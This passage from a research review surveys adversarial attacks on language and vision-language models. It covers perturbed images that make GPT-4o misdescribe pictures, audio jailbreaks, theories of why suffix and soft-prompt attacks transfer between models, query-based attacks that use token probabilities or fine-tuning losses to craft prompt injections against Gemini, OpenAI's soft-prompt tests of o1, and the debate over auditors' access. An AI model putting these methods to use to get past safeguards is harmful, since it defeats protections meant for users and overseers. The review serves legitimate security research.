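|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

With the largest limit, the attack also succeeded on 95% of pictures against GPT-4.5, 94% against OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reasoning models were no more robust than the ordinary ones, perhaps because they reason only in text, after the encoder has processed the picture.

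A careful viewer may notice a change of 16 levels, which is about 6% of the brightness range and sixteen times the change in Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known demonstration. The threshold for counting captions as similar is also low. Li and colleagues labelled each target with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and only 13% of GPT-4o's captions matched all of them. Still, several older attacks scored 9% or less on GPT-4o in the same test, so captions of unrelated pictures seldom pass by chance.

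### One change for every picture

Li and colleagues had to run a new optimisation for each picture. In *Make Anything Match Your Target*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a single change that would make a model treat any picture as the same target. Their method, also called Target-View Routed Meta Optimization, keeps the limit of 16 levels and still uses several open image encoders, but it averages over several regions of the target at each step, which makes the gradient less noisy. It also starts from a change that had already proved useful for many other targets.

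They used 100 targets, optimised each change on 20 pictures and tested it on 30 new ones. They also retested Li and colleagues' attack and counted success the same way.

| Attack | Tested on | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one change per picture | The picture it was made for | 91.2% | 80.3% | 14.5% |
| Li and colleagues, one change per picture | New pictures | 3.4% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
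| Lu and colleagues, one change per target | The 20 pictures used to build it | 85.5% | 75.5% | 25.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, one change per target | New pictures | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

Transferring an attack to a new model is a separate problem from transferring it to a new picture. A change made for one picture nearly always worked on GPT-4o, which it had not been optimised on, but almost never on another picture. The number of pictures used to make the change had a large effect. With two, Lu and colleagues succeeded on 95% of the pictures they had used and 9% of new ones, so the change was overfitted to the details of those two.

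For comparison, Lu and colleagues adapted an older universal method, which reached a 38.0% success rate on new pictures with GPT-4o. Averaging over several regions raised this to 51.0%, and most of the remaining improvement came from the better starting point. The "routing" in the name of their own method concentrates the attack on the parts of a picture that most resemble the target. It added only one percentage point on GPT-4o and slightly lowered the success rate on Claude.

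As with the earlier attack, complete matches were rare. On new pictures, captions from GPT-4o and Gemini contained all three of the target's keywords 9.9% of the time, while Claude's did 2.2% of the time. Claude resisted both attacks much better than the other two models. Its image encoder may differ more from those of open models, or Anthropic may process uploads differently, but outsiders can't see enough of the system to tell.

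A test that counts only descriptions matching the attacker's chosen target can make a model seem more resistant than it is, because it misses the other errors an attack causes. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 8 levels, its attack made Claude 3.5 misdescribe 67% of the pictures, but only 26% of the descriptions matched the target. For Li and colleagues' attack, the figures were 52% and 7%.

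Rates on somewhat newer models are lower but still substantial. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports success rates for Li and colleagues' attack of 66% on GPT-4.1, 53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% on Gemini 3 Flash and 34% on GPT-5-mini. The rate on GPT-4o in the same test was 65%, well below the original 95%, probably because the attack used only one source encoder. The attack succeeded about half as often on GPT-5-mini as on GPT-4o, but GPT-5-mini is a small model, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's larger ones.

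### Why a wrong description is not a jailbreak

When GPT-4o calls the apple pie a bicycle, it is answering a harmless request to describe the picture, so the attack doesn't have to overcome a refusal. The error comes from how the model represents the image. A jailbreak picture has to make the language model write something it would otherwise refuse to write, often in response to a request unrelated to the picture.

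Misdescription therefore requires less of the target model than a jailbreak does. Encoders trained on large collections of photographs must all distinguish pies from bicycles, so a change that makes three of them detect a bicycle has a fair chance of doing the same to a fourth. The language model then only has to describe what the encoder detected. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, jailbreak images failed even on VLMs with an encoder identical to the source model's. The encoder produced the same output in these VLMs, but their adapters and language models used it differently.

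The two groups of papers also define success differently. A caption can count as a success if it has the same main object as the target, while Schaeffer and colleagues required detailed and useful harmful answers. The 95% success rate on GPT-4o is therefore not evidence that image jailbreaks transfer to it. The failed transfers between open-weight VLMs also don't prove that GPT-4o is safe from image jailbreaks, because neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Rando and colleagues tested a closed model.

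The explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in more than their goals. Li and colleagues limited each colour value to a small change and used random crops to prevent overfitting. Schaeffer and colleagues used a simpler optimiser and suspected that their pictures were too loosely constrained. A cleaner comparison would apply the same limits and crops to both goals, with the same source and target models. The goal would be the likely cause if the jailbreaks still failed to transfer, but if they began to transfer, the optimiser would explain part of the earlier failure.

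An altered image that makes a VLM misdescribe what it shows can do harm without a jailbreak. A shop that uses a VLM to check product photographs could approve a banned item, and a blind user could receive a false description of a scene. As in prompt injection, the victim may be someone other than the person who altered the image. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not help, because these attacks don't involve a harmful request.

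### Attacks through sound

Some closed services also accept speech, which an attacker can adjust in the same way as pixels. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) describes recordings optimised on eight open-weight audio models and then played to GPT-4o-Audio. When the attacker controlled the whole recording and made a harmful request, the success rate was 0%, which the paper attributes to safety training and filters. A weaker attacker, who could only add sound to another person's request, succeeded in at least 13% to 34% of cases, depending on the source model. The two attackers have different aims, so these rates aren't directly comparable. *AdvWave* (2024) had also found that recordings optimised on a single open-weight model, SpeechGPT, transferred poorly to GPT-4o's speech service. The near-perfect success it reports on that service came from a separate black-box method.

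## Why some attacks transfer and others do not

Text suffixes built on open-weight models have often worked on GPT-3.5, but images that jailbreak one VLM almost never jailbreak another. One explanation, from Gupta and colleagues, is that attacks on the input data can transfer because different models receive the same data, while attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the other model's representations happen to line up with them. They support this with a short proof and with experiments on image classifiers, language models and VLMs. The proof is correct, but much of its conclusion comes directly from its assumptions, and it doesn't explain why a text suffix works on some models and not on others.

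### Two networks that compute the same function

Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, which is a list of $H$ numbers, and combines those numbers using weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

A second network holds the same information in different coordinates, related to the first by an invertible matrix $Q$:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^\top w.$$

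The matrix $Q$ cancels out of the second network's output, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both equally. If an attacker instead adds the same $\delta$ directly to each network's representation, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. These changes are equal only if $\delta$ and $Q\delta$ have the same component along $w$.

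For example, let $Q$ swap two coordinates. The first network represents some input as $(3, 5)$ with weights $(1, 0)$, and the second represents it as $(5, 3)$ with weights $(0, 1)$. Both output 3. If a change to the input moves the first representation to $(4, 5)$, the second moves to $(5, 4)$ and both networks output 4. But if the attacker adds $(1, 0)$ to each representation, the first network outputs 4, while the second has the representation $(6, 3)$ and still outputs 3.

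To estimate how much harm would carry over by luck, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. For an attack of limited length, the best direction on the first network is along $w$. The transfer ratio $R$, the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first, is then the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. Its average is zero, because the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. Its average size is

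$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the length of a Llama 2 embedding, this is about 0.012. The effect on the second network is on average about 1.2% as large as on the first, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

The paper's heading for this result states that the harm falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the formula shows a much slower decline, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$. Only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially:

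$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)t^2\right).$$

Increasing the number of dimensions from 1,024 to 4,096 halves the average size of $R$, from 0.025 to 0.012. The upper limit on the chance of keeping at least a tenth of the effect falls from about 1.2% to less than three in a billion.

### What the proof leaves out

The half of the proof about input data is true almost by definition, since two networks that compute the same function must respond identically to any input. Real chatbots compute different functions. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 responded very differently to the same adversarial suffixes, and the proof gives no way to predict which would resist.

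The other half depends on the random rotation. Two models trained on similar text with similar methods may have partly aligned representations, in which case more of an attack would transfer. They may also differ in ways that no rotation can describe, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

The calculation also assumes an attack of fixed size, but soft prompts usually have no size limit. In this linear model, an attacker could make up for a ratio of 0.012 by making the change about 80 times larger, in the half of cases where it pushes the right way. Real networks aren't linear, so a change that large would probably just disrupt the output. The proof is best read as showing that transfer between representations needs some source of alignment, and whether real models have one is an empirical question.

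### Changing activations in image classifiers

Networks that behave alike but started from different random weights are the closest real counterpart to the proof. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, to about 95% accuracy on small colour photographs. They then looked for a single change that would make a classifier assign 20 pictures of one class to another chosen class. They applied the change either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers.

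The pixel changes worked about as well on the other copies as on the ones Gupta and colleagues had attacked, or slightly less well. The activation changes mostly failed on the other copies. Neither allowing larger changes nor optimising on up to seven copies at once improved transfer, although larger changes did strengthen the attack on its source. Some changes to the earliest layer they tested did transfer. They suggest this is because representations so close to the input have had less chance to diverge.

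These results fit the explanation, although the pixel attack may have been easier. Gupta and colleagues set limits of 0.25 to 1.0 on the change to each value. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they often do, the largest limit would let the attack replace the whole picture with one of the target class, which should fool any good classifier.

### Soft prompts on eight language models

For language models, the representation attack was a soft prompt of 80 embeddings placed before the request. A soft prompt can be used only on models with embeddings of the same length, so Gupta and colleagues sorted eight models into three groups, with 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers per embedding. The groups mixed models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The researchers attacked each model five times, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers to new requests from 1 to 5 for being both helpful and harmful.

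The optimisation was unstable, and many soft prompts had little effect even on the model they were built for. The ones that worked on that model almost never raised the scores of the other models in the group.

This evidence is limited because the experiment did not test a text attack on the same eight models for comparison. Gupta and colleagues cite the transfer rates that Zou and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2, but that experiment used different source models and a different measure of success. Meade and colleagues found that plain GCG suffixes often fail to transfer between models from different developers. If suffixes also failed to transfer among these eight models, we could learn little about representations in particular from the soft prompts' failure.

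### Text and images on the same VLMs

The VLM experiment offers a better comparison because Gupta and colleagues used 16 adapter VLMs from the Prismatic suite, which Schaeffer and colleagues had also drawn on for their failed image attacks. Gupta and colleagues optimised each GCG suffix on two VLMs and 25 harmful requests, then tested it on the other 14 VLMs without giving them an image.

The suffixes transferred very unevenly. A single suffix could succeed on 0% of requests to one VLM and 100% of requests to another. Transfer tended to be stronger when the target contained the same language model as the source, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. This is expected, since the test used no images. Some of the high rates therefore come from targets closely related to the source.

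Successful suffixes did more than make the model start with "Sure". Some produced harmful and useful answers that looked nothing like the target text, and these attacks had a higher loss on the target than many failed ones. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the suffixes had broadly overridden the model's instructions.

The explanation for why jailbreak images don't transfer between VLMs treats text as a VLM's real data and an image as a disturbance to its activations. This is the least convincing step, because an image is also an input that every VLM receives in the same form, and in the proof any change to the input transfers perfectly, whatever happens inside the network. If jailbreak images don't transfer, the VLMs must be computing different functions of the pixels, which violates the proof's first assumption.

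Classifying image attacks as representation attacks also doesn't fit the high transfer rates of images that make GPT-4o describe the wrong object. Gupta and colleagues point out that the transferable image attacks they know of differ from their own in at least one way. Some put readable meaning into the image, some cause generally toxic output rather than compliance with a request, and some target one particular output rather than working on any request. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear which of these differences matters.

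### When representations line up

If representation attacks depend on alignment between models' representations, they should transfer between models that are aligned in this way. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets for up to 800 steps and saved a copy every 200 steps, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the new model as on the source model.

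The first measure of alignment was the average cosine between two models' vectors for the same text. It was above 0.9 for every pair of the fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for models developed independently. The second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which texts each model represents as similar, so rotating one model's vectors doesn't affect it. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned pairs but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent pairs.

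Some independent models therefore organise texts in almost the same way but in different coordinates, like the two networks in the proof. The cosine is the better guide to whether an attack on raw vectors will transfer, because such an attack needs the coordinates to match. The high CKA scores may be inflated, because the paper's formula does not subtract the average vector, and a large component common to all texts could raise the score by itself.

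The experiment can't separate the effect of alignment from that of similar behavior. Eight hundred steps of fine-tuning leave a model mostly unchanged, so the 13 models probably also behaved much alike.

In the VLMs, the mismatch appeared at the adapter. Among the VLMs that Gupta and colleagues could compare, no two represented pictures similarly just after the adapter, but those built on the same language model represented them very similarly by its last layer. When the researchers skipped the encoder and adapter and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks transferred. This result agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that the adapter blocks transfer. These attacks don't help someone who can only upload pictures, since there may be no picture that produces the optimised vectors. Gupta and colleagues did not test fusion models, which have no adapter, and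 only conjecture that Chameleon's pictures failed to transfer for a similar reason.

### Training a copy on the target's answers

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, could explain why one text suffix transfers and another doesn't. The difference between data and representations can't explain this, since both suffixes are data. Zou and colleagues' warning about Vicuna points to distillation, because a suffix that worked on Vicuna might exploit something Vicuna had picked up from GPT-3.5. This would also explain why GPT-3.5 was vulnerable when the open-weight models with similar safety training in Meade and colleagues' tests were not.

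Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea by distilling open-weight models. In one case, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answers that the target, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the Qwen model's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safety training, but the target received no harmful requests.

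In all three student-target pairs tested, jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked better on the target. This held for both a fixed collection of jailbreaks and new GCG suffixes optimised on the student. A student can therefore become a better stand-in for the target without training on the target's responses to harmful requests.

Angell and colleagues attribute the improvement to shared representations. To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 other prompts each model placed nearest to every prompt. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two sets of neighbour pairs, the similarity is

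$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

Two models that shared 50 of the 100 neighbours would score 50/150, or 0.33. Distillation raised the score for the Gemma and Qwen pair from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to about 59. The scores for the other two pairs rose by between 0.10 and 0.12.

Distillation also makes the student write like the target, so the experiment doesn't prove that the change in representations caused the better transfer. Similarity in representations and transfer also did not rise together during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. Training a student on a third model's answers would help show how much of the gain depends on copying the target in particular.

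### Similar models, similar weaknesses?

Angell and colleagues also looked for the same relationship without distillation, in 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each. Sampling ten was sensible because the answers to nearly one prompt in five ranged from completely harmless to completely harmful.

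For each pair of models, researchers calculated the chance that a jailbreak that worked on the target model had scored higher on the source model than one that failed on the target. This chance was never low for pairs with very similar representations. It was also high for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for predicting well which jailbreaks will transfer. The relationship between similarity and prediction was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

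This measure shows how well the source model predicts which jailbreaks will work on the target, not how many will. A target that resisted 99% of the jailbreaks could still score highly if the source model ranked the remaining 1% at the top. Also, most of the 33 strategies are role-play, encodings and other text edits rather than optimised suffixes.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) studied only GCG suffixes and compared CKA, a measure of similarity between models, with the success rate of transferred suffixes. Within families of related models, the rank correlation was 0.91, so suffixes transferred better between more similar models. Between families, it was −0.34. The correlations for three other similarity measures also reversed sign between families.

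Related models tend to share a tokenizer, training data and safety methods, any of which could make their representations similar and help a suffix to transfer. The negative correlation between similarity and transfer across families suggests that similar representations are partly a sign of these shared origins. It also makes similarity less promising as a way to predict transfer from Llama to GPT or Claude, because neither is in the Llama family.

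Wertheizer and colleagues then trained models to represent harmful prompts less like another model does. On Mistral, this cut the success rate of transferred suffixes from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also pushed the representations towards refusal, so the drop can't be attributed to reduced similarity alone. Reducing similarity without that push also brought the success rate close to zero, but at the strength this required, the model's answers to harmless prompts deteriorated, and a model that writes incoherently is hard to jailbreak whether or not attacks transfer to it.

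### Pushing a model away from refusal

Attacks can transfer better from one model to another than in reverse, even though the similarity between the two models is the same in both directions. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. They consider Llama the more strongly safety-trained of the two. Angell and colleagues average the two directions for each pair, which hides this kind of difference.

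Ball and colleagues studied the suffixes instead. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave them 10,000 suffixes for each of four open-weight models. They then measured how far each suffix moved a request's activation back along the refusal direction, the direction that Huang and colleagues' IRIS attack suppresses. If $a$ is the activation without the suffix, $a'$ the activation with it and $v$ the refusal direction, this push is

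$$\Delta = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v.$$

Suppose the refusal direction $v$ is $(1, 0)$ and a suffix moves the activation from $(3, 1)$ to $(0.5, 2)$. The push against $v$ is 2.5, and the activation also shifts by 1 at right angles to $v$.

Most of the analysis concerns whether a suffix made for one request works on another request to the same model. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama 2, with the other two models in between. The same increase in how similar the two requests were in meaning had a much smaller effect, always less than doubling the odds. A stronger push was also associated with success when suffixes made for Llama 3.2 were used on Qwen. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to show any pattern.

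They also rewarded the push during GCG's search on Llama 3.2. The average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting and fell below the original rate when they weighted the push too heavily. The push may well contribute to success, but increasing it this way helped only slightly at best.

### Suffixes that dominate attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how the suffix affects the rest of the model. They tested 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small Gemma 2 model on 741 harmful requests. Although GCG had optimised each suffix for a single request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

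The suffix affects the reply mainly through the chat markers between the user's message and the reply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped these markers from attending to the suffix, the attacks consistently failed. They also made most failed attacks succeed by replacing the attention output at the markers with the output from a successful attack on the same request.

They then measured how much of that output came from the suffix. At each layer, the attention output $t$ at the last marker is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. If the suffix contributes $s$, its dominance is

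$$D = \frac{s \cdot t}{\|t\|^2}.$$

For example, if the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the request $(1, -1)$, the total is $(4, 0)$. The suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, and the request's is 0.25. GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix, including jailbreak instructions written by hand, and nearly eliminated the harmful request's contribution. Because so little of the request reaches the markers, there is less to trigger a refusal, which may be how a suffix produces the push that Ball and colleagues measured.

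More dominant suffixes tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 at the most informative layer of Gemma 2 and 0.62 in Qwen 2.5, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The link held even among attacks the model refused, so it isn't merely a side effect of success.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the link by raising dominance and then lowering it. They first rewarded attention to the suffix during GCG's search and counted how many requests the average suffix worked on. They then weakened the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to the markers, using a set of attacks chosen so that 60% succeeded before this change.

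| Model | Requests broken, plain GCG | Requests broken, attention rewarded | Attacks that succeeded after weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 11.2% | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.1% | 9.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 35.1% | 38.6% | 16.3% |

Weakening attention lowered scores on two tests of ordinary ability by at most about two percentage points, so it did not stop the attacks simply by breaking the model. This makes attention the best-supported explanation for why some suffixes are more universal than others. But universality here means working on many requests to one model. Chat markers differ between model families, so a suffix that dominates Gemma's markers may not dominate another model's.

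### The missing tests on closed models

None of these five papers tested its explanation on a closed model. Most of their measurements require access to a model's activations, so an outside researcher can't check whether GPT-5's representations resemble Llama's or how strongly its chat markers attend to a suffix.

Distillation is easier to study from outside because it needs only the target's answers, but the evidence so far is indirect. GPT-3.5's vulnerability to suffixes built on Vicuna fits the explanation. In another comparison, Zou and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama models that had learned from Claude's answers had the highest average success rate across a group of black-box models. The average doesn't show whether the gain came from more successful attacks on Claude, as the explanation would predict. Angell and colleagues ran a more careful experiment, but only on open-weight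 targets.

The most relevant evidence from closed models concerns the refusal direction. Huang and colleagues measured this direction only in Llama 3, but their version of GCG with the refusal term transferred to GPT-4o better than plain GCG did. GPT-4o may therefore have a similar direction that the same suffixes suppress, or the suffixes may have worked in some other way. Only OpenAI can examine GPT-4o's activations to find out.

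## What closed services reveal, and what only their developers can test

A customer can't examine GPT-4o's activations, but some closed services return more than text. OpenAI's API has returned probabilities for some of the tokens a model might write next, and Google's fine-tuning service has reported how far a model was from the answers a customer wanted. An attacker can use either kind of information to judge whether a change to a prompt helped.

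An attack that uses these numbers is not a transfer attack, because the target itself guides the search. Let $\mathcal{L}_S$ be the loss on an open-weight source model, $\mathcal{L}_T$ the loss on the closed target, and $C$ the set of candidates that the attacker can afford to test on the target. The two kinds of attack look for

$$x_{\text{transfer}} = \arg\min_{x}\,\mathcal{L}_S(x), \qquad x_{\text{query}} = \arg\min_{x \in C}\,\mathcal{L}_T(x).$$

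If the target model scored the candidate inputs throughout the search, a successful attack shows that the target is vulnerable, but not that the same input would work on any other model.

### Token probabilities in place of gradients

GCG needs gradients to shortlist tokens, but not to compare the candidates by their true loss. If the target text is "pie" and a service reports a probability of 0.06 for it after one candidate prompt and 0.20 after another, the attacker keeps the second. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses an open-weight model to narrow down the candidates and the closed model's probabilities to choose between them.

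Hayase and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text instead of chatting. They tried to make it produce 574 harmful strings word for word. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of them with a budget of ten cents per string and on 86.0% with twenty cents. However, 28% of the strings needed no search, because the starting prompt already produced them. When the attack started from random tokens instead, it succeeded on only two of 20 strings.

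In a test on open-weight models, using the target's own loss made the attack much more successful. Suffixes optimised entirely on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna never made the 7-billion-parameter version produce the required string. The success rate rose to 38.8% when the larger model was used only to narrow down the candidates and the choice among them was based on the smaller model's loss. This took far more queries than the researchers allowed themselves on GPT-3.5.

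They also attacked OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text for several kinds of harmful content. They used these scores as the loss, so they needed no open-weight model. A single 20-token suffix got 99.2% of 554 new strings past the service, although about a third of the whole collection had passed without a suffix.

Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, used the same principle for jailbreaks. Their attack uses gradients from an open-weight model, then makes its final choices using the target's reported probabilities. The attacker can also train the open-weight model on the target's replies to make its gradients more useful. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of 84% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while its introduction reports 74% on the model's 1106 version, at an average of $0.88 per successful jailbreak. TAP, which needs only the target's text replies, reached 58% in the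 same comparison. Probabilities therefore improved the success rate, but attackers could succeed without them.

The language models that these attacks broke using OpenAI's service were all versions of GPT-3.5, which had also been an easy target for transferred suffixes. The results provide little evidence about GPT-4 or later models.

In early 2024, according to Sitawarin and colleagues, OpenAI's chat service returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, Cohere's returned them for every token, and Anthropic's returned none. Around September 2023, OpenAI had already stopped returning probabilities for text that the customer supplied. Hayase and colleagues then reconstructed those probabilities from other features of the service, at a higher cost, until OpenAI changed those features in March 2024. By May, the researchers knew of another way to infer the probabilities, but it would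 have made the attack much more expensive.

### A training loss from Google's fine-tuning service

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples, and report the training loss so customers can see whether the training is working. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used these reported losses to guide attacks. The attacker, as a customer, submits a prompt paired with the answer they want. If the training barely changes the model, the reported loss is close to the original model's loss on that answer. The losses were noisy, and Google's service shuffled the examples, so the researchers first had to work out which loss belonged to which prompt.

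Their goal was prompt injection. They took 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a public benchmark, and searched for tokens to put before and after each one. To find out how much the loss contributed, they also ran the search with random numbers in its place.

| Target | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with the reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
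| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

Using the reported loss to guide the search raised the attack's success rate by about 21 percentage points on each model. The gains over the original injections are larger, partly because Labunets and colleagues reported the best version of each injection from the whole search, while the original had only one version to score.

All the attacks together cost less than $10 because fine-tuning was free, but a single injection took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attack worked poorly when the injection tried to send the user to a fake password page, with success rates of around 20% and 10% on the two models.

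Labunets and colleagues also tested transfer, but only within the Gemini family. Injections optimised on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 89.0% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Injections from the search with random numbers did almost as well, at 85.5%, so the high rate is better evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash readily followed injected instructions than that an optimised attack transferred.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the training settings that the attack relied on, so that customers could no longer match the reported losses to individual inputs. OpenAI imposed a similar restriction around January 2025, while the researchers were testing their attack on GPT-4 models. They had not yet reported anything to OpenAI and don't know why it made the change.

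Labunets and colleagues doubt that such restrictions will work as a general solution, because honest customers need the same settings to train their models well. The provider could also scan training examples for attacks, but an attacker can disguise the examples, and an injected instruction may look harmless out of context. Reporting less about training makes the attack harder, but it also makes the provider's product less useful.

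### OpenAI's attack on its own reasoning models

A developer has white-box access to its own model, so it can attack the model with soft prompts and doesn't have to infer a loss from such reports. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's soft-prompt attacks on its o1 family of reasoning models.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model that reasons for longer is harder to attack. They gave models math problems in prompts that included a marked passage, and told the models to ignore anything inside it. The attacker controlled only that passage. In one version, the attacker tried to make the model give the correct answer plus one, such as 157 instead of 156 for 12 × 13.

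For the white-box attack, the researchers filled the passage with a soft prompt $e$. They first collected samples of the model's reasoning $c$ on a set of training problems. For a problem $q$ and the attacker's answer $\tilde{y}$, they then lowered the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(e) = -\log p\left(c, \tilde{y} \mid q, e\right).$$

The soft prompt therefore had to make the model likely to produce both the reasoning and the wrong answer that followed. The researchers then tested it on new problems while varying how long the model reasoned.

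Without limits on the vectors, a few of them brought the success rate close to 100%. The optimiser made some vectors more than 1,000 times as long as ordinary token embeddings. In a second version, the researchers repeatedly shrank the vectors to the average length of a real embedding. Longer reasoning then usually lowered the success rate, but the attack remained quite effective when it had enough vectors. The models did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

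The soft prompts did not work by making the models reason less, and in some cases the models reasoned for longer under attack. One of the length-limited vectors was far from any token's embedding, so a customer probably couldn't get the same effect by typing a prompt.

The experiment is direct evidence that continuous attacks work on a closed model when the attacker has its weights. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the attack did not have to overcome a refusal to make the model give a wrong sum. In the same paper, another language model rewrote harmful requests to get the o1 models to answer them, and longer reasoning made little difference to how often this worked. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules about which answers count as harmful. They call soft prompts an unrealistic attack on a closed service, but suggest that the soft-prompt results may give an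 upper bound on an attacker's success.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open-weight models more robust, but that it makes a model less robust if attackers can access the reasoning steps. Whether a provider shows customers the reasoning therefore matters for security, as does whether it shows them token probabilities. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, and that model size doesn't explain this.

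Internal access does not guarantee a strong test. Labunets and colleagues cite a Google report on Gemini 1.5 Flash in which a genetic algorithm, with internal access and 15 million queries, got the model to disclose sensitive information in at most 9% of cases. Their own 65.3% success rate, reached without internal access, isn't directly comparable, because Google looked for strings that worked across many cases and they built a separate injection for each. Still, Google's low figure was not proof that Gemini 1.5 Flash was safe from optimised injections.

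### Should outside evaluators have the same access?

If only the developer can run the strongest attacks, everyone else has to trust its account of the results. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors should be able to use a model's weights, activations and gradients, and to fine-tune it. Gradient attacks find failures more efficiently than queries do, and some rare failures are hard to find by querying. Withstanding gradient attacks is also better evidence of a model's robustness than withstanding typed prompts alone. An auditor with internal access can also test the model separately from its filters, whereas a customer who receives a refusal can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped the request.

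Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew, voluntary external audits of leading closed models up to January 2024 had relied mainly on queries and replies. Companies had also argued against deeper access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

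*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for starting with black-box access. With it, an auditor tests the system as people will use it, can run the same test on any model, and handles fewer secrets. The paper treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. If a product takes only text, a soft prompt that breaks the model may not correspond to anything a user could do. The argument is weaker when a developer claims that a model is safe even if somebody steals its weights, because a thief could use soft prompts.

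The main security objection to giving outside evaluators a model's weights is the risk of theft, which grows with each additional person or computer that has a copy. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluators with sufficient access to frontier models, but it also describes model weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states.

Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights. Under what they call *de facto white-box access*, the weights stay on the developer's systems and the auditor runs computations on them through an interface. An auditor could then submit a loss function and receive its gradient. Casper and colleagues also propose secure rooms on the developer's premises and legal penalties for leaks. An interface flexible enough for serious research may still leak more than its designers expect,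 as the fine-tuning service did.

Secrecy is harder to resolve, because evaluators may need the facts a company most wants to keep from competitors. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations of closed models will work only if the developer and the evaluator can both protect their private information. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under human control.

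### The embedded evaluators of 2026
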